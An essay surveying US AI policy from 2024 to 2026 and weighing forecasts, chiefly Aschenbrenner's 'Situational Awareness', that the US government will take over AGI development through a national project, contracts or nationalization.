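# US AI policy from 2024 to 2026 and the forecast of a government takeover of AGI development

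## The forecast and what would count as a government takeover

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as skilled people. Forecasters define it differently, and the differences affect the dates and odds they give. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers, and most are American, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Compute means the chips, data centers and power used to train and run the models. Since 2024, American researchers, officials and forecasters have argued over whether the federal government will leave AGI development to the companies or take charge of it.

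So far the government has mostly followed a private-led strategy, in which companies fund, own and direct frontier AI while the government removes obstacles and buys the products. Federal officials have counted state AI laws among these obstacles and have tried to override them through federal law or action, which is called preemption. In 2026 the government also put pressure on individual developers and discussed owning shares in them, which fits the private-led strategy less well. People interpret this record in opposite ways, partly because they define a takeover differently.

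### Aschenbrenner's forecast

The best-known forecast of a takeover came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to keep AI systems smarter than people under control. On June 4, 2024, he released a book-length manuscript, *Situational Awareness*. He argued that AGI would arrive as soon as 2027, as Kannegieter (2024) summarized in an early critique. In the part on government, *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project, which he called The Project, by 2027 or 2028. He also thought the country would need one under any administration, but he described his main claim as descriptive, meaning that the project would happen whether people liked it or not.

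He attached rough dates to the steps:

- **2025/26:** "Truly shocking" gains in capability. AI beats PhDs at raw problem-solving and brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year in revenue.
- **Around 2026/27:** The mood in Washington turns somber, and officials begin to ask whether the country needs an "AGI Manhattan Project".
- **2027/28:** Companies train models on clusters of chips costing more than $100 billion, and AI agents start to automate software engineering and other office work widely.
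- **Late 2026 to 2028:** The Project gets under way.
- **2028/29:** An intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply.
- **2030:** Superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than any human.

The argument relies heavily on two precedents. In late February 2020 hardly anyone in authority took Covid seriously, and within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars. The response to the atomic bomb was slower. After Einstein's letter to the President in 1939, the government formed an advisory committee, which gave the physicist Enrico Fermi about $6,000 (some $135,000 today) and for months ignored a British finding that a bomb was inevitable. The full-scale effort began only in December 1941. If AGI follows this pattern, the government will do very little for a long time and then a great deal at once. A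 year or two of federal inaction is therefore weaker evidence against the forecast than it might seem, which also makes the forecast hard to disprove before its last date has passed.

The forecast depends on a change in mood. Aschenbrenner expected this to come from frightening demonstrations, such as AI that helps novices make bioweapons or hacks critical systems on its own, and he thought the discovery of Chinese spies inside the AI labs would probably be a major trigger. Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quoted his warning that American labs would leak key AGI breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months, a window that closed in June 2026.

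Aschenbrenner expected an arrangement less drastic than the word "takeover" suggests. His forecast did not require nationalization in the strict sense, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, though he allowed that this might happen. He compared the likely arrangement to the Defense Department's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, private companies that build weapons to government order. Cloud providers, AI labs and the government might form a joint venture through defense contracts. The labs would agree to merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), much as they had made commitments to the White House in 2023. Congress would appropriate trillions for chips and power, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. In a footnote he conceded that this would be unusually private for weapons of mass destruction, since companies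 make components for nuclear weapons but the government never lets them possess a finished one. Once the dangerous period had passed, he expected the companies to go back to selling civilian products, as Boeing had gone from building bombers to the 707.

Licensing rules and safety standards did not amount to the takeover he forecast. He considered such plans a category error because he expected a crisis resembling a war, in which officials would make life-or-death decisions based on ambiguous data. In his example, they must decide whether to delay a training run by three months because safety measurements look worrying, while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. He doubted that a regulator could make such decisions in time and wanted a government chain of command to make them, though he admitted he was not confident that a government project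 would be competent.

Aschenbrenner's forecast is broadly that the government ends up "at the helm", with some specific details, including merged labs, trillions of dollars from Congress, and researchers at a secure site. He called his account extremely abbreviated and left the mechanics open, so a government project without a formal merger could still fulfill the forecast. By his reasoning, stricter regulation would not be enough.

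### *AI 2027* and the call for a Manhattan Project

A second forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), came out in April 2025. It describes the next few years in a dated story about a fictional leading developer, OpenBrain. According to Anderson-Samways and Delaney's *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, it predicts that by 2027 the US government will have entered a close partnership with the leading American developer and will control key decisions about training and deployment. This is a weaker condition than Aschenbrenner's Project, since a partnership with one company would meet it without any merger.

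*AI 2027* has more than one ending, and the government goes further in the one where AI development slows down. In that ending, the United States centralizes compute, combines its leading AI projects and brings in outside oversight, and a joint committee of company leaders and officials ends up in control of the superintelligence. To do this, the President uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive branch compel private companies to serve national defense needs. A commenter in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes a passage in which he uses the act to effectively shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain.

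Daniel Kokotajlo told a Lawfare podcast that *AI 2027* is a "scenario forecast", one of many possible futures, so an error in one step is only weak evidence against his wider view. His next scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, is even less of a prediction. In a later Lawfare conversation, he described it as a recommendation that assumes the government does what he and his co-authors advise.

By then, officials were making the Manhattan Project comparison themselves. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how economic relations with China affect national security, submitted its annual report on November 19, 2024 (*2024 Executive Summary*, 2024). MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations was for Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for racing to and acquiring AGI.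 The Commission defined AGI as systems as good as or better than people across all cognitive domains, and it also wanted a role for the Pentagon.

The Commission's proposal is a recommendation rather than a forecast, and the Commission can neither appropriate money nor order anyone to build anything. The proposal does show that the idea had reached a bipartisan body close to Congress five months after Aschenbrenner published. The Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy, according to the news article *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They proposed the Apollo program instead, which they saw as an effort of the whole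 society.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* defines such a project as one that the US government initiates, that consolidates private AI resources such as compute, and whose total spending on compute reaches a share of the economy similar to that of the Manhattan or Apollo programs at their peak. An ordinary defense contract with one lab would not meet this definition, however much control it gave the government. Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing would leave room for such a contract.

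### The IAPS workshop and its two-part test

In 2025, Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, tried to estimate the likelihood of a government takeover of AGI development. They needed to define a takeover clearly enough that forecasts could be scored.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney used "AIR-10" in place of AGI, meaning a system that makes leading teams' research on algorithms and new model designs progress ten times as fast. In principle, one could test for it by randomly assigning research teams to either ten weeks of work without any AI newer than 2022 or one week with the candidate system, then having judges rate the results without knowing which teams had used the system. They conceded that in practice a panel of experts would probably have to decide. The threshold is close to Aschenbrenner's definition of AGI as a system that could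 compress a human decade of algorithmic progress into less than a year.

They then defined a government-led project by two conditions, both of which must hold:

1. The government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model.
2. The government acquires the final model, and so decides how, or whether, to deploy it.

An arrangement can count as a takeover even if the company chooses the data, runs the training day to day and keeps a copy of the model. But the government must both control development and acquire the model. For example, the White House might receive a daily report on a leading company's training run and have the power to order a halt, but never use it, and the company might deploy the model itself. That would not count, because the government would not have acquired the model. A law requiring the company to hand over a copy of any model with certain military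 uses would not count either if the government played no part in training, because it would not control development.

Eleven of the 26 people invited took part in the three-hour online workshop. Six were professional forecasters, and five were experts on US AI policy with experience at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and a national laboratory. Each gave an estimate alone, then saw the others' numbers and reasons, looked at historical data, discussed the disagreements and revised. They estimated the probability that a government-led project builds and acquires AIR-10, assuming that someone first develops it in the United States by the end of 2035.

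The average answer was 34%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. The average 90% interval ran from 11% to 61%, where each participant's interval marked the range in which they thought an ideally informed and rational forecaster's answer would fall. The participants also divided the total among five forms that such a project could take:

| Form | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
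| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one centralized project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company voluntarily signs a contract and does the work in its own lab | 9% |
| Government lab | A lab that the government owns or runs does the work from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalized company | A private lab starts the project and a government lab finishes it | 4% |
| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to build the system in its own lab | 3% |

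The consortium, the contractor and legal compulsion make up 26 of the 34 points, and none of them requires the state to own an AI company. The workshop participants agreed with Aschenbrenner on this. They thought that the political climate ruled out nationalization for now, staff might resign in protest, and the government would not want to pick one winner among several strong companies.

Some workshop participants disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether the government would act in time. Four argued that AIR-10 might arrive within several years, too soon for a slow-moving government to have a project in place. Aschenbrenner expects equally fast progress but concludes that the shock will prompt Washington to act in time, if clumsily. If he is right, rapid gains should alarm officials and quickly lead them to take control of development. The skeptics in the workshop would expect officials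 to notice late and then ask for the finished product. Three participants said outright that the government was more likely to acquire such a system after a company had built it.

The historical data supported higher estimates. The organizers sorted 35 American technologies into five groups and found that the government had led development of 78% of megaprojects, 63% of ambitious scientific technologies, 57% of dual-use technologies, 40% of general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI systems. Weighting the five groups equally gives 59%. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates after seeing the data, but final estimates stayed close to initial ones. The main dispute is which group AI belongs to, and the data cannot settle it. Past AI systems are the most direct comparison and give the lowest figure, but they date from a time when no government had much reason to want control.

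The 34% figure summarizes what eleven informed people believed in 2025, some of whom the organizers found through their own professional networks. It can serve as a starting probability for judging the later record, with two cautions. The forecast window runs to 2035, seven years beyond Aschenbrenner's last date for The Project. The forecast also covers only the first AIR-10 system, so a government project that started on time but finished second would not count, even though it would fit much of what Aschenbrenner wrote.

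### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Anderson-Samways and Delaney contrasted their result with a 13% forecast on Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, that a government project would develop the first "transformative" AI. By July 2025 the forecast on that question, *What type of research group will develop the first transformative AI?* (2023), was 15%. A related question asks about the first AGI. On October 26, 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave an 11% chance that the group that develops it will be part of a government project and an 87% chance that it will be part of a for-profit corporation. The government figure was unchanged from July 2025, despite the government's much rougher treatment of AI companies in 2026.

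Part of the gap between 11% and 34% probably comes from differences in wording. If a private company builds AGI under a government contract and officials decide when training starts and stops, the project is government-led by the IAPS test, but a Metaculus forecaster could reasonably count it under for-profit corporations.

Forecasts on other Metaculus questions look more favorable to Aschenbrenner's prediction. On *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020), the median date was November 22, 2027 in October 2025 and February 19, 2028 a year later, inside the window Aschenbrenner gave. The two sets of forecasts are compatible because a government can launch a large project and a company can still reach AGI first. On Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025), forecasters gave a 20% chance in November 2025, and 23%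 in June 2026, that the US government would take control of any American AI company or project before 2029.

### A ladder of government involvement

Government involvement in AI companies can range from leaving them alone to owning them. Cheng and Katzke (2024), in *Soft Nationalization*, argued that it was unrealistic to expect a new Manhattan Project, because frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants and resembles no industry that a government has nationalized before. They instead expected soft nationalization, in which the government gains increasing control over privately owned developers through rules, contracts and pressure. The Metaculus question *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* also lets forecasters predict "soft" and "hard" nationalization separately for each company. Barnett and Scher (2025),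 in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, describe four scenarios for the response to advanced AI and favor one of them, an internationally coordinated halt to frontier development. Two others fall within the range of government involvement described here. One is a "Light-Touch" world much like today's, and the other is a "US National Project" in which the government races to build advanced AI itself. They doubt that the light-touch world can last, because they expect governments to step in as AI becomes more strategically important.

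Six government roles cover most of this range: customer, tester, gatekeeper, shareholder, director and owner. The table compares each role with the two forecasts, the Commission's proposal and the IAPS test.

| Role | What the government does | Aschenbrenner | *AI 2027* | Commission | IAPS test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Buys access to models that companies have built for the market | No | No | No | No |
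| Tester | Examines models for dangers but cannot stop them | No | No | No | No |
| Gatekeeper | Can block a release or halt a training run | No | In part | No | No, half the test at most |
| Shareholder | Holds a minority of a developer's shares | No | No | No | No |
| Director | Decides when training starts and stops and takes the finished model, while companies do the work | Yes | Yes | Yes, if Congress funds it | Yes |
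| Owner | Owns the lab that builds the model | Yes, beyond what he required | Yes, beyond what it forecast | Yes, if Congress funds it | Yes, if ownership comes before training ends |

The tester mainly uses pre-release testing, in which officials get access to a model before the public does to evaluate its dangers. If a company needs the tester's approval to release the model, the tester becomes a gatekeeper. The shareholder holds an equity stake, meaning shares in a company, with or without a vote on how it is run. The roles are not in strict order of power, because a government with non-voting shares in a developer has less say over its models than one that can forbid their release. But IAPS classes any lab in which a government agency owns a majority stake as a government lab.

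The yardsticks differ most on timing. Suppose a company builds AGI alone and the government seizes it the following week. Under the IAPS test, this would not count as a government-led project, because officials did not control development. Aschenbrenner could fairly claim to have been right, since he wrote that the government would of course step in if a lab developed superintelligence tomorrow. But the merged lab and the secure site would have come too late to protect the secrets, his main reason for wanting them.

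A government could also meet the test in a situation few people would call a takeover. Anderson-Samways and Delaney note that their two failing cases could pass if the government combined them. One law would let the President stop a training run, and another would require the developer to hand over a copy of the model. Each looks like regulation, and Congress could pass them years apart for unrelated reasons. A government with both powers could meet the definition of a government-led project even if the company kept its shareholders, staff and products.

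## The case that US policy contradicts the forecast

Someone who doubts Aschenbrenner can point to two and a half years of federal policy since he wrote. The strongest version of the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state preparing to take over AGI development would assemble money, legal authority, staff and an institution to run the work.
2. By December 2026 the US government had assembled none of these, and its policy was moving away from public control.
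3. Each year of private building makes a takeover more expensive and more disruptive.
4. So the probability of a government project by the end of 2028 should be lower now than in June 2024.

The forecast would come true if the government directed or owned AGI development. Federal officials could therefore test or buy many more models without weakening the argument that US policy contradicts the forecast.

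### What the government has not assembled

Aschenbrenner expected Congress to appropriate trillions of dollars, but the administration has put far less into companies' shares. In February 2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research group, put the total at about $10 billion for stakes in dozens of businesses, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Most of that went to the chipmaker Intel. Amazon alone has pledged up to $50 billion for AI and supercomputing infrastructure to serve government customers. In *Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken*, Zhang concluded that under the Genesis Mission, a federal program that applies AI to scientific research, Washington is "standing in line like a customer" for services it does not control.

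The administration has also claimed few new legal powers. According to Fox Business' *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China*, Trump signed an order in 2026 that set up a voluntary framework for companies to share certain advanced models. In October 2026 he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that coordinates federal AI policy and is named for his preferred term for AI. Its charter says members will recommend ways to use existing authorities to strengthen the federal response to AI incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*.

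The Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to an institution for AGI, but it is far from a government project to build it. Trump had said he would model it on the Space Force, the military branch he founded in his first term, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). He instead created a panel of four senior officials, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry. The panel has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role, and it will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Nobody coordinates AGI development the way the government coordinated the Manhattan and Apollo programs. Private firms did much of the work in those programs, but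 the government planned and scheduled it and seldom bought off-the-shelf components, according to an earlier Washington Examiner opinion article, *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI*.

Hiring would be hard even with an institution in place. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026) argued against nationalizing AI. According to a summary in TBPN Digest (2026), his reasons were practical: top researchers earn tens of millions of dollars, governments have a poor record of scaling advanced software, and private companies built the strongest models even in China, where the state is far more powerful. These are good reasons to expect a government lab to fail, but they apply less to a contract under which the same researchers keep their employer and their pay while officials decide when training starts and stops.

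### How quickly governments assemble projects

A lack of preparation is not strong evidence against the forecast, because governments have not usually prepared for such projects years ahead in wartime. The United States began its full-scale atomic bomb effort in December 1941. The Army set up the Manhattan Engineer District eight months later, and by the spring of 1943 scientists were moving to Los Alamos.

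The Trump administration has also shown that it can improvise. In August 2025 Trump called on Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over past ties to China. Days later he announced that the government would take 10% of the company, a figure he said he had suggested to Tan. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told CBS News that the administration had acquired all its stakes in companies without legislation, in an "ad hoc, completely improvised" way. Supervising a training run would be harder than negotiating a share purchase, because it requires people who understand the training.

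Aschenbrenner expected little federal action before a shock, so two years without much are only weak evidence against his forecast. But if a government AI project followed the timetable of the atomic bomb project, Washington would have to commit by about the end of the summer of 2027 for a research team to reach a secure site by the end of 2028. A contract with one company could come together faster. Even so, if the lack of preparation continues, it will become much stronger evidence against the forecast over the next year.

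Commenters on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, an essay that disputes Aschenbrenner's forecast, debated whether the government could be preparing in secret. One was fairly sure that no AI project of this kind existed yet, because top researchers had not visibly left public life. Another answered that Harry Truman, as Vice President, had never heard of the Manhattan Project. The first commenter has the better case, because officials could hide a plan or a legal opinion but could hardly hide several hundred well-known researchers changing jobs, or trillions of dollars in appropriations.

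### Why the policy favors private companies

The skeptics have better evidence on the direction of policy. The 2025 AI Action Plan cut regulation, private investors financed the Stargate data centers, and federal officials tried to override state AI laws. Clayton also rejected a pause on more advanced models in a CNBC interview on September 30, 2026, and said that consumer-protection and product-liability laws could already deal with harms from AI. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'* describes this as close to Trump's position that AI development should not be stifled, and says the Force's charter calls for addressing threats without overregulation. Mint's *The high political cost of Trump's loyalty to Jensen Huang* says that by late November Trump was building his second-term legacy on a bet that what is good for AI companies is good for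 America.

These statements are about regulation, though, and a government can dislike regulating an industry without ruling out directing it. In explaining their positions, officials have cited national security and competition with China. Clayton called superintelligence a national security issue and said the risk of not being first was high. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House "AI czar" early in Trump's second term, warned on television that an "FDA for AI", a regulator that would approve models as the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs, could cause the US to lose the race to China because the American lead was only six to nine months.

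On this reasoning, private leadership is a means of staying ahead of China, so officials have grounds to leave the companies alone while they are ahead and keeping their secrets. If officials came to believe that Chinese spies had stolen the leading model, the same reasoning could support a takeover. Aschenbrenner expected that kind of event to change minds in Washington. Clayton's favorite comparison, aviation, is consistent with either outcome. He told CNBC that the government had promoted aviation and safety at the same time, and Aschenbrenner's comparison with Boeing draws on the same industry.

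The administration has also already departed from its ideology by taking stakes in companies. In early June 2026 the Cato Institute estimated that it held stakes in roughly 20 companies, according to Fortune (2026). By December Cato's count was 41. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that the Republican Party's economic position had moved from that of the free-market economist Milton Friedman to that of Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury Secretary, who wanted the state to foster industry. Townhall's *Sam Altman Is Looking to Hand Uncle Sam a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) reproduces a post that spread the remark widely.

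By the end of the year Trump was considering a stake in Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips. In *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder*, Primack (2026) wrote of free-market capitalism, "that ship has long since sailed". But the administration was divided. According to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent objected that Nvidia did not need government aid, and Trump worried about accusations of insider trading.

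All this makes it harder to infer federal restraint from Republican principles. It is weaker evidence for the forecast itself, because a minority shareholder does not decide when a training run starts or stops. Timing also slightly supports the skeptics' case, because Trump's term runs until January 2029 and a project within Aschenbrenner's window would almost certainly require this administration to change its approach.

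### The price of a takeover

Private development has made the leading AI companies very expensive. In July 2026, 5% of OpenAI was worth about $42.6 billion, which implies roughly $852 billion for the whole company, or about 85 times what the government had committed to all its stakes as of February. Ma (2026) reported in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* that OpenAI and Anthropic were also considering stock market listings in 2026. A listing would add many shareholders with reasons to resist a seizure, and a larger business would expose more customers to any disruption.

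This premise is sound for ownership but much less so for control, which the government could gain without buying the companies. The President could invoke the Defense Production Act, and a contract could give officials authority over training without transferring any shares. The IAPS workshop participants likewise put most of their probability on forms of takeover that leave companies in private hands.

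Private development may even make government control easier. One commenter on *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argued that advanced AI requires a step that is hard for rivals to reproduce, which is making the chips and assembling a cluster that costs around $100 billion. He compared it to isotope enrichment, the difficult and detectable part of making a nuclear weapon. If companies concentrate their compute in a few huge sites, a government could supervise or seize those sites. Another commenter, however, warned that if enough compute and know-how spreads before officials notice, taking over the first developer will gain them only about a year, because others will soon have the same technology.

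Disruption is the harder problem to avoid, because a government that halted training or claimed a model would risk losing the researchers it needed. That risk is greater if officials act by force than if the company consents. The growth of the private industry therefore makes some forms of The Project less likely, especially outright nationalization, but has little effect on the odds of a voluntary contract.

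### Opposing a takeover and predicting that none will come

Many people oppose nationalization without predicting that it won't happen. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute rejected both "hard" nationalization (outright government ownership) and "soft" nationalization (equity stakes or wealth-sharing partnerships). (Cheng and Katzke use "soft nationalization" more broadly.) Thierer thought both kinds rest on the idea that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. He argued that markets discover which ideas work, whereas officials who co-owned AI systems would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He preferred broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations.

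His account of the politics almost reverses the skeptics' second premise. He described the administration's efforts to encourage AI as part of a brief period of moderation and wrote that extreme proposals were "back on the menu". He saw support for them among progressives, populists, national security hawks and even AI companies.

Sacks wrote in a similar spirit on June 5, 2026, after Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public own 50% of the largest AI companies. He blamed the companies' chief executives for frightening people about job losses and joked that he could almost support the plan as a "stupidity tax". But he warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress. He argued that a central government AI would be more dangerous than a central bank digital currency, because it could rewrite history, enforce ideological conformity and make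 benefits depend on approved behavior. Unlike his warning about overregulation, this objection would still apply if China were gaining in AI, since he wrote that America would not win the race if it ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

Opposition of this kind lowers the odds of a takeover only if it influences the people who would order one. Sacks has more influence than most critics, and in October 2026 he was still advising the President. But Ma reported that later on the day of Sacks's post, Trump told reporters he expected to meet AI companies about a partnership in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Trump was talking about sharing the profits, so this is weak evidence of what he would do about training runs, but it does show that an adviser's public warning did not settle the matter.

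Fewer people predict that a takeover is unlikely, and those who do qualify the prediction. *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* argues that electricity, steel and computing never led to a Manhattan Project, even though armed forces depend on them. The paper still predicts that governments and militaries will take an extreme interest in AI. Futurism reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, thought a government project did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory". Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, considers seizure of the leading companies unlikely in most democracies. But he counts equity stakes, dependence on government purchases and national security vetoes as early nationalization, which he concludes has already begun.

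Cowen firmly opposes a takeover but predicts one under certain conditions. In Marginal Revolution's *A simple model of AI governance* (2026), he wrote that he trusts private companies with strong AI more than any administration, but that a federal government which feels it has no control "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wants permanent, limited interference that gives officials both some control and the feeling of it. If he is right, the second premise is backwards, because a government that left the companies entirely alone would be more likely to seize them in a crisis than one that already had a modest say in what they did.

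## The case that the forecast still stands

Two groups deny that the federal record contradicts Aschenbrenner. One says that his forecast is not yet due, because he expected Washington to do little until late in the development of AGI. The other says that the government is already gaining control of AI development and does not need to own the companies. The two positions are hard to reconcile, since the first group thinks little has happened so far and the second thinks a great deal has.

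### A forecast that is not yet due

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner wrote that the United States would at first seem "asleep at the wheel", so cutting regulation and leaving data centers to private investors fits his forecast for the early years. He expected the government to step in late, as it did with the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard saw that a bomb was possible years before most of his colleagues, who mocked his appeals for secrecy. Experimental results changed the skeptics' minds, and the government acted once most scientists believed a bomb was near. Aschenbrenner expected the same sequence in AI, with scientists, executives and officials gradually agreeing that AGI is close.

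This is a good defense, but it doesn't support the forecast. Hands-off policy in 2024 and 2025 is about as likely if a takeover is coming in 2028 as if none ever comes, so it should not change anyone's estimate much in either direction.

Some people go further and count the private boom as progress toward The Project. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* called Stargate "a step in that direction" and noted that its yearly investment, about $100 billion, roughly matched what the Manhattan or Apollo program would cost at its peak in today's economy. But private investors are paying for Stargate. If private spending counts as a sign of The Project, as public spending would, then no source of AI funding could count against the forecast.

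### Whether the forecast can fail

Aschenbrenner predicted that a government AGI project would be under way by the end of 2028. Separately, he claimed that officials will take charge of AGI once they see that it is near, whenever that happens. He wrote that the open question was when the government would step in, and he allowed that it might not notice until the middle of an intelligence explosion.

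The dated claim can clearly fail, though people need to agree on what to look for. Traders on Manifold's *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, a prediction market, bet on three conditions taken from his text:

- At least 200 researchers on the core team move to a secure location.
- The project is primarily a matter of national security.
- The project spends a trillion dollars on compute before the market closes.

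In January 2025 the market probability was 35%. One trader rightly objected that a trillion dollars by 2029 was a very high bar. The government could spend a third of that on a secret training site and the market would still resolve against Aschenbrenner. Another trader pointed out that such projects tend to be secret, so people would dispute a negative result. The market's conditions also leave out who decides when training starts and stops, one of the two criteria Anderson-Samways and Delaney use to identify a government-led project.

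The conditional claim is harder to disprove. If AI progress slows, the dated claim will fail, but a defender can still say that the moment of alarm never came. The conditional claim would fail if officials came to share Aschenbrenner's view of AI and still left the companies in charge. Something like this may have begun. By autumn 2026 the Director of National Intelligence was calling superintelligence a national security issue while rejecting a pause on more advanced models. A defender can answer that officials who use the word do not yet feel the fear Aschenbrenner described. That answer is fair for now, but it will become much less convincing if officials keep saying such things through 2027 and the companies remain in charge.

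Several of Aschenbrenner's intermediate steps can already be scored:

- **AI beats PhDs at problem-solving (2025/26): mostly right.** By September 2025, according to Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, OpenAI's o3 model was outperforming PhD-level experts on advanced science questions and ranked above more than 99% of human competitors on a coding benchmark. Benchmark questions are narrower than the problems that PhDs work on, so this is not quite everything he predicted.
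- **A frightening demonstration (before the change of mood): partly right.** Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release and gave it only to selected organizations. This was a company's warning about its own product, which is less alarming than an attack.
- **Discovery of Chinese spies in the labs (no firm date): not yet.** *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national project, claimed that Chinese intelligence had "almost certainly" penetrated every frontier lab. An allegation is weaker than catching a spy, and Washington kept to its private-led strategy afterwards.
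- **Washington asks whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project (around 2026/27): early, but without the mood.** The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed one in November 2024. Senator Marsha Blackburn has since written a draft bill that mentions "potential nationalization" in connection with superintelligence. The President, however, has remained publicly enthusiastic about AI.
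- **The Project gets under way (late 2026 to 2028): no public sign by December 2026.**

Aschenbrenner's predictions about AI have so far been more accurate than his predictions about politics. But a skeptic of a government takeover could have accepted the AI predictions in 2024, since a purely private boom would also make them come true. Only the political predictions could show which side is right, and most of them are not yet due.

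Forecasts on Anthony's Metaculus question about a Manhattan or Apollo project for AGI support Aschenbrenner's prediction less than their recent medians suggest. In July 2025 the median date was April 2029, just outside his window. By October it had moved almost a year and a half earlier, to November 2027, with only 89 forecasters taking part. The July forecasts were also very spread out, with a quarter of the probability before February 2026 and another quarter after September 2044.

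### Control without ownership

Cheng and Katzke accept that the government will want control of frontier AI, but they think Aschenbrenner got the form wrong. Their argument starts from premises that he would accept. Private American labs lead the field, advanced AI will affect the balance of military power, and the US government treats technological superiority as a top priority. They conclude that it will take more control over the labs, but they consider consolidation into one national project unlikely for three reasons:

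- **Politics.** Policymakers believe that competition is one reason the United States leads in AI. A single project would remove competitors and the variety of technical approaches, so officials would see it as a threat to that lead.
- **Practicalities.** Google and Meta have built their frontier labs into the rest of their businesses. The government could hardly buy companies worth more than $1 trillion each, and taking only the labs would undermine their owners' long-term plans.
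- **Law.** Shareholders and companies would fight a seizure in court and in Congress.

Cheng and Katzke also argue that in nearly all scenarios, some combination of policy levers would satisfy national security concerns, and total nationalization would be a last resort. They list thirteen groups of levers, each running from mild to severe. For training runs, the government might first require companies to report large runs, then to get approval before starting, then to hold a license, and in the extreme case it might ban runs above a certain size. For management, it might begin with advisers and move on to board seats and a say in choosing executives, as it did with the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008.

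They also predicted that Washington would not slow AI development unless rivals such as China agreed to do the same. This responds to the skeptics' point about the direction of policy, because deregulation is evidence against government control only if control would have slowed the companies down. An administration can cut safety rules, reject a pause and speed up data center construction while demanding more say over who uses the models and for what.

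Cheng and Katzke disagree with Aschenbrenner less than they appear to. They describe The Project as nationalizing all frontier research, but he said that it need not involve literal nationalization. They still disagree about whether separate labs will end up in one joint effort. The legal obstacles may be smaller than Cheng and Katzke suggest, too. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the Defense Production Act, read literally, also lets the President control the distribution of essential materials and facilities. The government could take up most of the available compute and so in effect ban frontier training outside its own project, without owning any lab. She adds that lawyers dispute whether this would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

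By 2026 the government had pulled some of these levers. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published that June in a journal of global affairs, came after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of its models and a temporary federal restriction on one of them. It describes a takeover as a gradual escalation in three stages:

1. **Visibility.** The government learns what the labs are doing, through mandatory reporting, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters and security requirements.
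2. **Conditional permission.** The government gains access to training runs and a say over certain releases, over who may use dangerous capabilities and over whether a company can publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model.
3. **Operational integration.** Labs develop some models in classified settings, depend on defense and intelligence contracts, and work in secure facilities. The government directs part of their capacity and has priority access to chips and power.

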